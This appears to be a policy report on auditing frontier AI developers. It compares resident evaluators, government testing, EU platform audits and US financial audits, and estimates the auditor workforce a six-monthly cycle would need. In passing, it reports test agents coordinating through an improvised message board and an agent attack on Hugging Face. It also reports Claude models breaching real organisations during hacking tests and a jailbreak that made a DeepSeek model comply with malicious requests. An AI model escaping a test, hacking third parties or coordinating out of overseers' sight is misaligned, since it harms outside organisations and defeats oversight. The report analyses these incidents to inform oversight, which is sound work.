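Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, doubts that this amounts to employee-like access. She told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has approved a list of employees for such conversations. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so employees are unlikely to use this channel for complaints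 about management.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and OpenAI has a procedure for giving assessors official statements about things they learn informally. This procedure is somewhat useful because an informal remark is weak evidence until someone confirms it.

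The Hugging Face incident seems to make the restriction on messages harder to defend. A resident who could read staff discussions might have learned in May that a team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and asked what the agents were doing. A resident limited to approved colleagues would have had to guess that there was something to ask about.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not yet fulfil Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI can plausibly say it is keeping the accord, which never required employee-like access, but the pledge was much stronger.

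### Whether residents can stay independent

Evaluators who work among a developer's staff for months may start to see problems as the staff do. The risk is greater if they already knew each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

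The post is a polemic that accuses Amodei, without good evidence, of intending to sabotage regulation, but its other objections deserve an answer. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. It told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get teams of resident examiners whose members rotate, while six people at a frontier laboratory would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people cannot cover the whole company, but visiting auditors would have the same difficulty. Ten auditors who spent two months at a company twice a year would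 supply 40 person-months of work a year. Six full-time residents would supply 72, and they would not have to relearn the company's systems every six months.

Rotation would reduce the familiarity problem, but some knowledge would be lost with each change. If a new resident needs three months to learn how the company works, that takes up a quarter of a one-year posting but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Two years might be a sensible compromise, with postings staggered so that somebody always knows the systems. Rules on money also help. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods.

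The strongest argument for resident evaluators is that they learn things a more distant auditor would not. Von Arx values conversations with employees because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots. METR also publicly described Anthropic's redactions, which is some evidence that METR will embarrass its host when it has the right to. But that evidence is limited because it comes from one report in the first weeks of an arrangement, when both sides have reason to behave well.

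The arrangement's most serious weakness is that Anthropic can end it, which legislation could change. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. A law would still have to specify who appoints them. If the company kept that choice, an evaluator hoping for a second posting would have much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hoping for next year's contract. Assigning auditors to companies, a possibility raised in the November report to California's governor, is a better model than Anthropic's own programme.

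### The case for government testers

Gottheimer argues that third-party audits alone are inadequate for the most advanced models and that the government should have to review these models. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave regular assessments to licensed private organisations and let the government restrict a model only in emergencies.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, develops the argument further. It argues that an independent private market in assurance does not yet exist and will take time to develop, so the government has to provide the service first. The government could later transfer the work to approved private firms, provided it kept the authority to act when they failed. This reverses the order in both federal texts, which create a legal demand for private auditors in the hope that supply will follow.

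In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, which relies on a new industry of private assessors. She also argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Licensing rules, applications and oversight of the assessors make sense for an industry with hundreds of clients, but one public team might well start sooner when only five laboratories each need two assessments a year. Its staff would also not depend on the companies for fees.

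Khan presents this as a choice for policymakers and acknowledges that the team does not exist. An evaluator needs access to the models, current methods and people with the developers' skills, and she thinks the government now has none of these in the necessary form. The government does have classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but Khan points out that agencies lack the workable clearance and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them for model testing.

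### What the two government bodies can do now

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its $15 million appropriation would pay for about 50 specialists at a full cost of $300,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

In autumn 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 tests. When testers used a common trick to bypass refusals, one of the DeepSeek models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because they are free to download.

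The UK's AI Security Institute is considerably larger, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. But it too has no legal power to demand access or delay a release.

Tests like these examine models and their safeguards but not how the company's staff behave. Government testing could therefore replace much of an adequacy assessment but very little of a compliance audit. OpenAI's June plan accordingly combines testing by CAISI with a yearly private audit of compliance.

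### Queues and political pressure

A government tester that examines every frontier model before release can delay the whole industry. OpenAI's plan addresses this with a deadline, after which the developer may release the model even if CAISI has not finished. Khan observes that developers would then have to undergo only as much testing as CAISI had the capacity to carry out before the deadline.

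Suppose five laboratories each release four models a year, and a government team needs six weeks to test one. Three teams can test all 20 models if the releases are evenly spaced. But if four companies submit models in the same week, the fourth has to wait six weeks for a team and another six for the result. If testing had an eight-week deadline, that company could release its model before the test was complete. Without a deadline, it would fall six weeks behind its rivals for reasons unrelated to safety. A fourth team would prevent this delay but have less testing to do for the rest of the year, when it could develop new tests.

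Officials could use government testing to delay a company they dislike or hurry a favoured one through. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. It wants clear standards and a defined procedure for restricting a model, so that the consequences do not depend on "political whims". Officials can also use the results of sound tests for political purposes. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof of American dominance in AI.

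The June events also support a reply to this objection, because the administration pressured both companies even though no law required testing. A published standard and a written test result would give a company something to contest in court, which an informal request does not. Private auditing would also be open to political influence, because under both federal texts the Commerce Department would decide which auditors receive and keep a licence.

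### Comparison with an audit every six months

The table compares the June federal draft, METR's arrangement at Anthropic and CAISI's role in OpenAI's plan.

| | Six-monthly audit | Resident evaluators | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fixed dates, with extra audits on CAISI's order | Throughout the year | Before each release, unless the deadline passes |
| Access | Legal right to records, staff and systems | Broad, but the company can withdraw it | Mainly the model |
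| Independence | Company chooses a licensed auditor | Company chooses the evaluator and can dismiss it | No fees from the company, but politicians control the budget |
| Secrecy | Confidential report to officials | Public report with the company's redactions | Secure government facilities, but another holder of company secrets |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The Decoder reports that in June Amodei called for qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and also for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. This division of labour is sensible because private testers can change their methods quickly, while a decision to keep a product off the market needs public authority and a right of appeal. Models would still queue for testing, however, since the agency would have to wait for the testers' results.

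Residents' clearest advantage is timing, since they would have been on site during the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI's own employees were present throughout, noticed some of the signs and let the test continue. Residents would have helped only if they had recognised the danger and could have reported it to someone with the power to act. Under the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI, that person still works for the company. A legal duty to report imminent danger to a regulator, like the one the FRONTIER Act places on assessors, would make residents much more useful.

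Periodic audits would still be useful if a company had a permanent team of resident evaluators. Visiting auditors who have not spent a year with the company's staff are more likely to question practices that everyone there takes for granted, including the residents' own methods. These audits could probably be annual, because the residents would cover what changes faster. Amodei's November principles for legislation include both, listing testing and auditing separately from embedded evaluators.

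## Earlier audit mandates: online platforms and company accounts

Two older laws make large companies hire private auditors at fixed intervals. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has produced two rounds of yearly audits and most of a third. US securities law has required audited accounts since the 1930s, and Congress tightened the system in 2002.

The DSA is the closer precedent, and Cooley names it as one for the Illinois audits. Its auditors judge how well a technology company controls harm from its own systems, and they started without settled standards. The DSA's extra duties for very large search engines will also apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, because the European Commission designated it as one on 31 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).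 Those duties include a yearly audit. On the timetable the first platforms followed, OpenAI's first audit would come around the start of 2028, when the Illinois duty begins.

### What the DSA asks of an auditor

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give it access to all relevant data. For each duty in the Act, the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends a remedy unless the opinion is simply positive. The company publishes the audit report and an account of what it did about the recommendations. Zornetta (2026) counts these audits among the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms reported about themselves.

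Some duties are specific, such as confirming receipt of a complaint, but others are very broad. Articles 34 and 35 require a company to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections, public health and children. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the Commission's detailed audit rules require the auditor to analyse whether the company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". In the terms of the AI bills, the DSA therefore requires one firm to carry out both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment every year.

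### Who did the audits, and how long they took

All 19 companies in the first round found an auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting networks, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). In the second round, 23 services published reports, but the shopping site Temu and one pornography site had not published theirs by December 2025. The law created a market for audits quickly, but most of the work went to accounting firms that already had the staff and the clients.

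Google reports that EY finished its second-round audits on 27 August 2025, 88 days after the end of the year they covered. X (2025) published an audit by the accounting firm BDO for the ten months to 30 June 2025, and dates BDO's report to 1 September, 63 days after that period ended. These figures don't show how long the audits took, because auditors can start before the period ends.

Both reports became public only in late November. A failure at Google in June 2024 could therefore have taken almost 18 months to reach readers. Six-monthly audits would cut the longest wait to about a year, but the six months between the end of the audited period and publication would remain unless everyone also worked faster. At EY's pace, an auditor on a six-monthly cycle would spend nearly half of each period finishing the report on the previous one.

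### What the opinions concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of the 23 second-round reports were negative overall. Only the streaming site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

The opinions on individual duties were milder than the overall verdicts. Only 6 per cent were negative, down from 11 per cent in the first round, while the positive share rose from 72 to 79 per cent. A company can evidently fail overall because of a few breaches, so the overall verdict does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG firms audit some of these platforms, so KPMG has an interest in showing that the system is improving.

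The results for four duties in the second round are more informative.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind a risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

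An auditor can check the last duty, sending notices, by looking for a message and a date, and more than four in ten companies failed it. Nobody had defined how much was enough for measures against risk to count as effective, and auditors usually approved these with comments. Holznagel and Albert both read the first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a risk assessment process existed and was documented, without judging its conclusions. The better verdicts on risk measures therefore don't necessarily show that platforms were better at reducing risk than at sending notices. A legal requirement to assess adequacy evidently doesn't guarantee that auditors will do it.

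Reports are also hard to compare. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second, although its auditor was the same. Part of that increase comes from how KPMG counted the opinions, because the auditor gave one for each article of the Act and KPMG counted it once for every duty in the article. BDO rated no single duty negative for X, but gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

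### Why auditors declined to give opinions

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give conclusions on the main systemic risk duties. EY left out 14 provisions at Facebook, and KPMG left out six at TikTok. The auditors reasoned that the Commission was already investigating and might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an association of accounting networks, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. A few gaps had other causes; Zalando's auditor, for instance, cited insufficient evidence.

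Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. His argument is persuasive, since any auditor may be proved wrong by later evidence, and an investigation is a reason to look harder. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip duties on these grounds. It opened a wider evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026, due to finish by November 2027, but The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) does not list the audits among the evaluation's topics.

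The same habit would do more damage in AI. If auditors withheld judgement whenever a regulator opened a case, an audit of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could have reached no conclusion on how well the company contained its test agents, which readers would most want to know. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence to the law that requires auditors to reach a conclusion even when a regulator is investigating.

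### Whose standard the auditor applied

An auditor needs criteria that define what counts as compliance. For its Facebook audit, EY mostly copied the wording of the Act as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions of the Act's vague terms. EY's contract stated that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms, although many of the suspected risks arise in the recommendation system.

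Holznagel gives an example of what this approach can miss. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of this feed, which made the option nearly useless. EY's report did not mention the problem, though testing for it required only a phone.

A useful by-product of the reports was that they made the companies' internal benchmarks public. Facebook, for example, treats 72 hours as "timely" for deciding a complaint, and restricts a user for 24 hours only after seven infringements in a year. Researchers and regulators can now debate whether those figures are reasonable. An AI audit would be worthwhile even if it only made a developer reveal what it means by "appropriate safeguards".

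### The auditor that X replaced

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, gave conclusions even on duties under investigation and was the only auditor to give negative ones on systemic risk. For example, X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, and FTI found that X had counted this policy as a safeguard without asking whether it also created risk. X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and withheld conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

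Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture". One case can't settle that. AliExpress was the only other company of the original 19 to change auditors, though companies with milder reports had little reason to. But no rule stopped X from replacing FTI, and other auditors will remember that when they decide how blunt to be.

FTI has remained blunt. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first such rating had not changed Pornhub's policy, so even a strict auditor needs a regulator willing to act on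 its findings.

### Do audits decay into box-ticking?

Sceptics argue that compulsory audits turn into box-ticking, because a checklist costs auditors little to apply and is easy to defend in court. The client learns what is on the checklist and prepares the right documents, so the audit results improve even if nothing else does.

Some of the European evidence is consistent with this. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, a report by campaign groups, compared the first two rounds of platforms' risk reports, from a period when the share of positive audit opinions was rising. It found no meaningful change in how companies dealt with threats to public debate and elections. The comparison covered only one subject and examined the companies' risk reports rather than the audits, but effective audits should have improved those reports.

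Most DSA audits were procedural from the start, so "decay" is not quite the right word. Auditors did not simply become softer either, since the share of negative opinions on whether companies told people about decisions rose from 15 to 43 per cent between the two rounds. The audits seem to be about as demanding as their criteria. That is encouraging for the third round, in which most companies measured their child protection against guidelines that the Commission had published in July 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* cautions that the guidelines are not binding, so auditors may not all apply them. But companies and auditors can at least argue about a text that the company did not write.

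More frequent audits could make box-ticking worse, because an auditor with half the time has less opportunity to design new tests and can reuse the last audit's checklist. But a return visit after a few months, which does not have to be a full audit, is a good way to check whether a fix has lasted. KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections to how they handle reports of illegal content, with little evidence that these would last.

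### A yearly audit with lighter checks in between

Financial regulation in the United States has long combined deep and light checks. Once a year, an auditor examines a listed company's accounts by testing samples of transactions, confirming balances with banks and customers, and watching staff count the inventory. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects.

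The company also publishes accounts for the first three quarters of its year, and the auditor only reviews these. In a review, the auditor questions managers and compares the figures with earlier periods and with its own expectations. It normally doesn't trace them back to invoices or bank records, so it concludes only that it is not aware of any material change the accounts need. Companies have 40 or 45 days to file a quarterly report, depending on their size, so the review has to be quick.

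Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, two of the largest frauds in US history. The Act added tests of internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Managers must assess the controls, and at larger companies the auditor also gives its own opinion on them. The auditor might pick 25 payments from different months and look for the second approval on each. This closely resembles checking whether an AI developer finished its evaluations before approving a release. Even after the frauds, Congress required the assessment and the auditor's opinion only once a year. For the quarters in between, it required chief executives to certify the accounts and disclose significant changes in controls.

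Applied to AI, this pattern would mean one full compliance audit a year with shorter reviews in between. A reviewer could compare figures that should match, as accountants do. If a developer had released six models but could produce only five evaluation reports, the reviewer would ask about the missing report. The reviewer would also ask about changes to the safety framework, exceptions that managers had granted, and progress on the last audit's recommendations. Suppose a full audit takes 10,000 hours and a review takes 1,000. Two full audits a year would take 20,000 hours, while one audit and three reviews would take 13,000. The second schedule would also put the auditor in contact with the company four times a year instead of twice.

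The financial calendar suits adequacy assessments less well, because a developer's models can gain new abilities in the middle of the year. A separate review after each new release, which Brundage and colleagues want, would suit these assessments better. The FRONTIER Act as introduced requires the harder examination more often than the easier one, which is the opposite of the financial pattern. The officials who write its rules could bring it closer to that pattern by letting one of the two adequacy reports be a lighter update when no important model or safeguard has changed.

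### Who checks the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditing firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors review selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

In its 2024 inspections, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an inadequate audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Since the four largest firms are the best-resourced in a mature profession and had been inspected for two decades, new firms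 auditing frontier AI would be unlikely to do better at first. Without inspections, nobody would know how well the new firms were doing.

The DSA has no comparable inspectorate, and it lacks the US rules that make it awkward to dismiss an auditor. A listed company in the US must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing firm. It must also file a letter from that firm stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Under such a rule, X could still have replaced FTI, but FTI would have had the right to reply in public. An AI law could include the same requirements with almost no added burden.

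### Accounting has agreed standards

The comparison with finance is limited because accountants work from detailed shared rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for US company accounts, and the oversight board writes those for audits of listed companies. Competent accountants will usually record the same lease the same way, but AI assessors of equal competence could reach very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how they treated cheating.

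Supporters of AI audits can reply that accounting standards grew partly out of auditing, so lawmakers might have waited a very long time if they had wanted good auditing standards before requiring audits. Congress began to require audited accounts in 1933, when the profession had few written rules. In 1938, investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the warehouses or written to the customers, and usual practice at the time did not require either check. Within a year, the profession had made both standard.

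This reply works well for compliance audits of AI developers. After a few rounds, auditors will know which records companies tend to lack and which questions expose a missing approval, and they can write that down. It works less well for adequacy assessments, because nobody can observe a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the way that a visitor to a warehouse can see that stock is missing. Accountants also had many bankruptcies and frauds to learn from. AI assessors will hopefully have very few catastrophes, so they will have to learn mostly from near misses, which they can do only if companies report them.

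Standards do not end disputes either. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Holds the Power to Tax, Not to Decide Accounting Rules* (2025) describes how a House committee tried to pressure the accounting standards board by withholding its funding. A body that set standards for frontier AI would deal with fewer, richer companies and would probably face more pressure of this kind.

### Records made when the decision is made

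Financial auditors also rely on records made as events happen. Since 1977, US law has required listed companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail, so auditors can examine entries that staff made at the time. The AI bills are largely written as though such records will exist. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but objects that it does not ensure such records are kept. Without them, he argues, oversight begins too late. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* states that auditors cannot give an opinion without examining the records.

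An auditor's right to see records does not help if nobody wrote them. Suppose a manager approves a release in March before the biological evaluation is finished, because a competitor is about to launch. In November, with the auditor due, the manager writes a memo saying that the early results were reassuring. The memo may be honest, but the auditor can't tell what the manager knew in March, and the manager may no longer remember exactly.

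The objection is somewhat overstated, since AI companies' computers log a great deal automatically. An auditor could establish from the logs when the evaluation finished and when the model went on sale, but logs rarely show why someone decided to go ahead. When OpenAI's staff advised in June that the hacking test did not need to stop, the useful record would have been a dated note of who decided, what they had seen and whether anyone disagreed. A law could require such a note for each release, each exception to the framework and each serious alert. The note would take perhaps an hour to write, and the company could lock it against later changes.

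Good notes would also weaken the case for frequent audits, because an auditor would rely less on people's memories.

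## Whether enough auditors exist for a six-month cycle

No existing audit scheme requires a full examination every six months. Online platforms and listed companies undergo one a year, METR's team works at Anthropic year-round, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did a one-time job. A fixed six-month cycle appears only in the two federal texts, neither of which is law.

| Case | Frequency | Subject | Auditor | Access | Publication | Consequence |
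|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June federal draft | Every six months | Compliance and adequacy | Licensed firm that the developer chooses | Records, staff, systems | Confidential, apart from pooled summaries | Fines for breaking the framework, none for a weak one |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yearly | Compliance | Competent third party, no licence | Records, staff, systems | Redacted copy | Fines for breaches |
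| FRONTIER Act, assessment of the largest developers | At least every six months | Mainly adequacy | Licensed firm that the developer chooses | Operations and records | Redacted copy | Emergency order if danger is imminent |
| Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance | Competent third party, no licence | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Redacted copy | Fines of up to $3 million a violation |
| METR at Anthropic | Continuous | Risks and safety practices | Non-profit that the company chooses | Most internal systems | Public, with the company's redactions | None, and the company can end the access |
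| Inquiry at OpenAI | Once | How the models behaved | METR and Redwood Research | Records that OpenAI supplied | Public, with the company's redactions | None |
| EU platform audits | Yearly | Compliance and adequacy | Mostly accounting firms | All relevant data | Public report | Company must respond, and the regulator may act |
| US listed companies | Yearly, with lighter quarterly reviews | Accounts and, at larger companies, controls | Accounting firms that a public board inspects | Books, staff, outside confirmations | Public opinion | Investors and regulators can act on a bad opinion |

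California is left out here because its laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Without a precedent, judging whether the six-month cycle is feasible requires counting the people who could do the audits and the weeks the work would take them.

### The specialist non-profits

METR has the most relevant experience, but it is small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, and METR's website lists 25 technical employees. Six METR people already work at Anthropic, about a quarter of the listed employees if all six are technical. METR has also taken on work at OpenAI.

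The limit seems to be qualified researchers rather than money. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay for about 140 people for one year. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers even with the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explains that developers' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs people who could otherwise work for the developers.

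METR might also not want the job. It has never accepted payment from a frontier developer for an evaluation. Under a law that makes developers hire and pay their auditors, it would have to change that policy or work for free, and its donors might reasonably object to subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world. METR could accept public money more easily, and a small part of its income already comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

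METR's ties to the industry are mostly personal. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that several employees came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including one who had just left Anthropic. METR uses free computing from developers but refuses donations from employees of frontier companies.

Apollo Research has shown that it is willing to work inside a developer. According to Mowshowitz, its six-person team at OpenAI will examine four claims about covert misbehaviour by models and publish two reports. Transluce has a six-week engagement to study the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and it hopes for about eight more weeks in early 2027. Both groups have skills that an adequacy assessment needs, but neither has assessed a whole company.

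Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to press for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January, towards a target of $13 million that would pay for 14 staff for two years. Those 14 posts would add little to the number of people who could carry out an audit, because AVERI mainly promotes audits and works on standards for them.

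TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) says that AVERI accepts computing credits from frontier developers but no cash. The Decoder reports that AVERI has taken money from employees of AI companies. METR would refuse such donations. Fathom, another AVERI donor, helped draft the FRONTIER Act, its chief executive told CNBC. This is not improper, but the field is so small that it is hard to separate the people who would set audit standards from those who campaign for audits.

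### Security testers and the Irregular incidents

Firms that test security by breaking into networks are much more common, though few specialise in AI. Irregular, a security company that tests how well frontier models can hack, is one of the few. Its customers are AI developers so, like any firm, it has a financial incentive to keep them happy.

Some of the hacking tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular in 2026 reached real companies. In such a test, the model is supposed to attack an invented target on a closed network, but it may break into a real system if someone sets up the network wrongly. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software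 package that ran on 15 systems. By September there was a fourth incident, and The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article about METR, reports that METR would spend eight weeks investigating all four.

A contract with a specialist did not prevent the breaches, whoever made the configuration errors. This is a serious reason not to rely on testers' reputations, since an auditor testing a more capable model could accidentally do more damage. The breaches do not show that outsiders are worse at containment than developers, because OpenAI's own staff ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. After an initial search of its own evaluations, METR reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of an agent hacking a third party.

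Licensing could help, since officials could refuse a licence to any applicant that cannot show how it isolates its tests, and could require licensed firms to report an escape within days. A self-review rule like California's would stop a firm from auditing the containment of tests it had run. That rule is sensible, but it would exclude the firm most familiar with the tests.

Good tests of a model's hacking ability also need expensive materials. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to responsibly test whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid for them too. At those prices, ten would add $500,000 to $1 million to the cost of an audit, and each would lose much of its value as a test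 once a developer had seen it.

### The large accounting firms

The largest accounting networks each employ hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, so any of them could easily assign 20 to frontier AI. They know how to sample records and test internal controls, which is most of what a compliance audit involves. Three of them carried out nearly all the first EU platform audits within a year of being needed.

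The large auditors have much less experience of frontier models and would have to buy it or bring it in from other firms. Accenture, a consulting firm that CNBC groups with them, is evidently willing to do this kind of work. It owns a specialist AI business called Faculty, and Anthropic said in September that Faculty employees would work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would pay for this work directly, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

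Large professional firms have an advantage over specialists in independence because they rely less on any one client's fees. A specialist with six equal clients would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each, which is over the limit of 10 or 15 per cent used in some other fields. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15 per cent and 11 to get below 10. For an accounting network, even a $10 million audit is a negligible share of revenue. But these firms also advise businesses on adopting AI, so a developer may be a supplier or partner as well as a client, and the fee share would not reflect those ties.

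Accounting firms with a few specialist subcontractors should be enough for Illinois's yearly compliance audits by 2028. It is less certain that there will be enough auditors for adequacy assessments. In those assessments, the European auditors mostly checked that a process existed rather than evaluating its conclusions.

### How many people the work would need

The number of auditors needed depends mainly on how deep each audit goes. Suppose each developer is audited twice a year. In a light version, ten people spend 12 weeks on each audit, and there are six developers. In a deep version, 30 people spend 20 weeks on each audit, and there are ten developers. These figures are assumptions, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten American firms at the frontier supports both developer counts.

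The estimate for the middle version of the audit is based on Apollo's work at OpenAI, where six people spent four months, or about 104 person-weeks, on one subject. An audit of a whole company would cover at least five subjects: models in internal use, information security, safety decisions, incidents and the developer's own tests. If each took as much work as Apollo's did, an audit would need about 520 person-weeks. The table assumes a full-time auditor works 48 weeks a year.

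| | Light | Middle | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Team and time for each audit | 10 people, 12 weeks | 30 people, four months | 30 people, 20 weeks |
| Person-weeks a year with six-monthly audits | 1,440 | 6,240 | 12,000 |
| Full-time staff with six-monthly audits | 30 | 130 | 250 |
| Full-time staff with yearly audits | 15 | 65 | 125 |

The middle figure could be too high. Narrow tasks have sometimes taken far less time than Apollo's, and one METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring system in three weeks. The figure could also be too low, because 104 person-weeks covers only an examination of four claims, and an assessor would also need biologists. Auditing yearly instead would probably cut the work by less than half, because each audit would cover twice as many months of records.

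Finding thirty people for the light version is realistic, particularly if half are accountants. The middle version needs more than two and a half times METR's workforce, and the deep version needs five times as many. These comparisons understate the shortage, because METR's staff already have research and other work to do. The July federal bill would need about 100 people to carry out six compliance audits a year at the light version's 120 person-weeks each, and eight assessments a year across the four largest developers at the middle version's 520 each.

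The totals also depend on the audits being spread evenly over time. Under the June draft, every developer would have to hire an auditor by the same date, so the first audits would probably overlap. Six simultaneous light audits would need 60 people for 12 weeks, and six mid-sized ones would need 180 people for four months.

The industry as a whole could afford the salaries. At $500,000 a person, they would come to $15 million a year for the light version, $65 million for the middle one and $125 million for the deep one. One light audit would cost $1.25 million, close to the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second assurance level. The salary figures exclude computing costs, such as METR's $400,000 of credits at OpenAI.

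### Fitting an audit into 26 weeks

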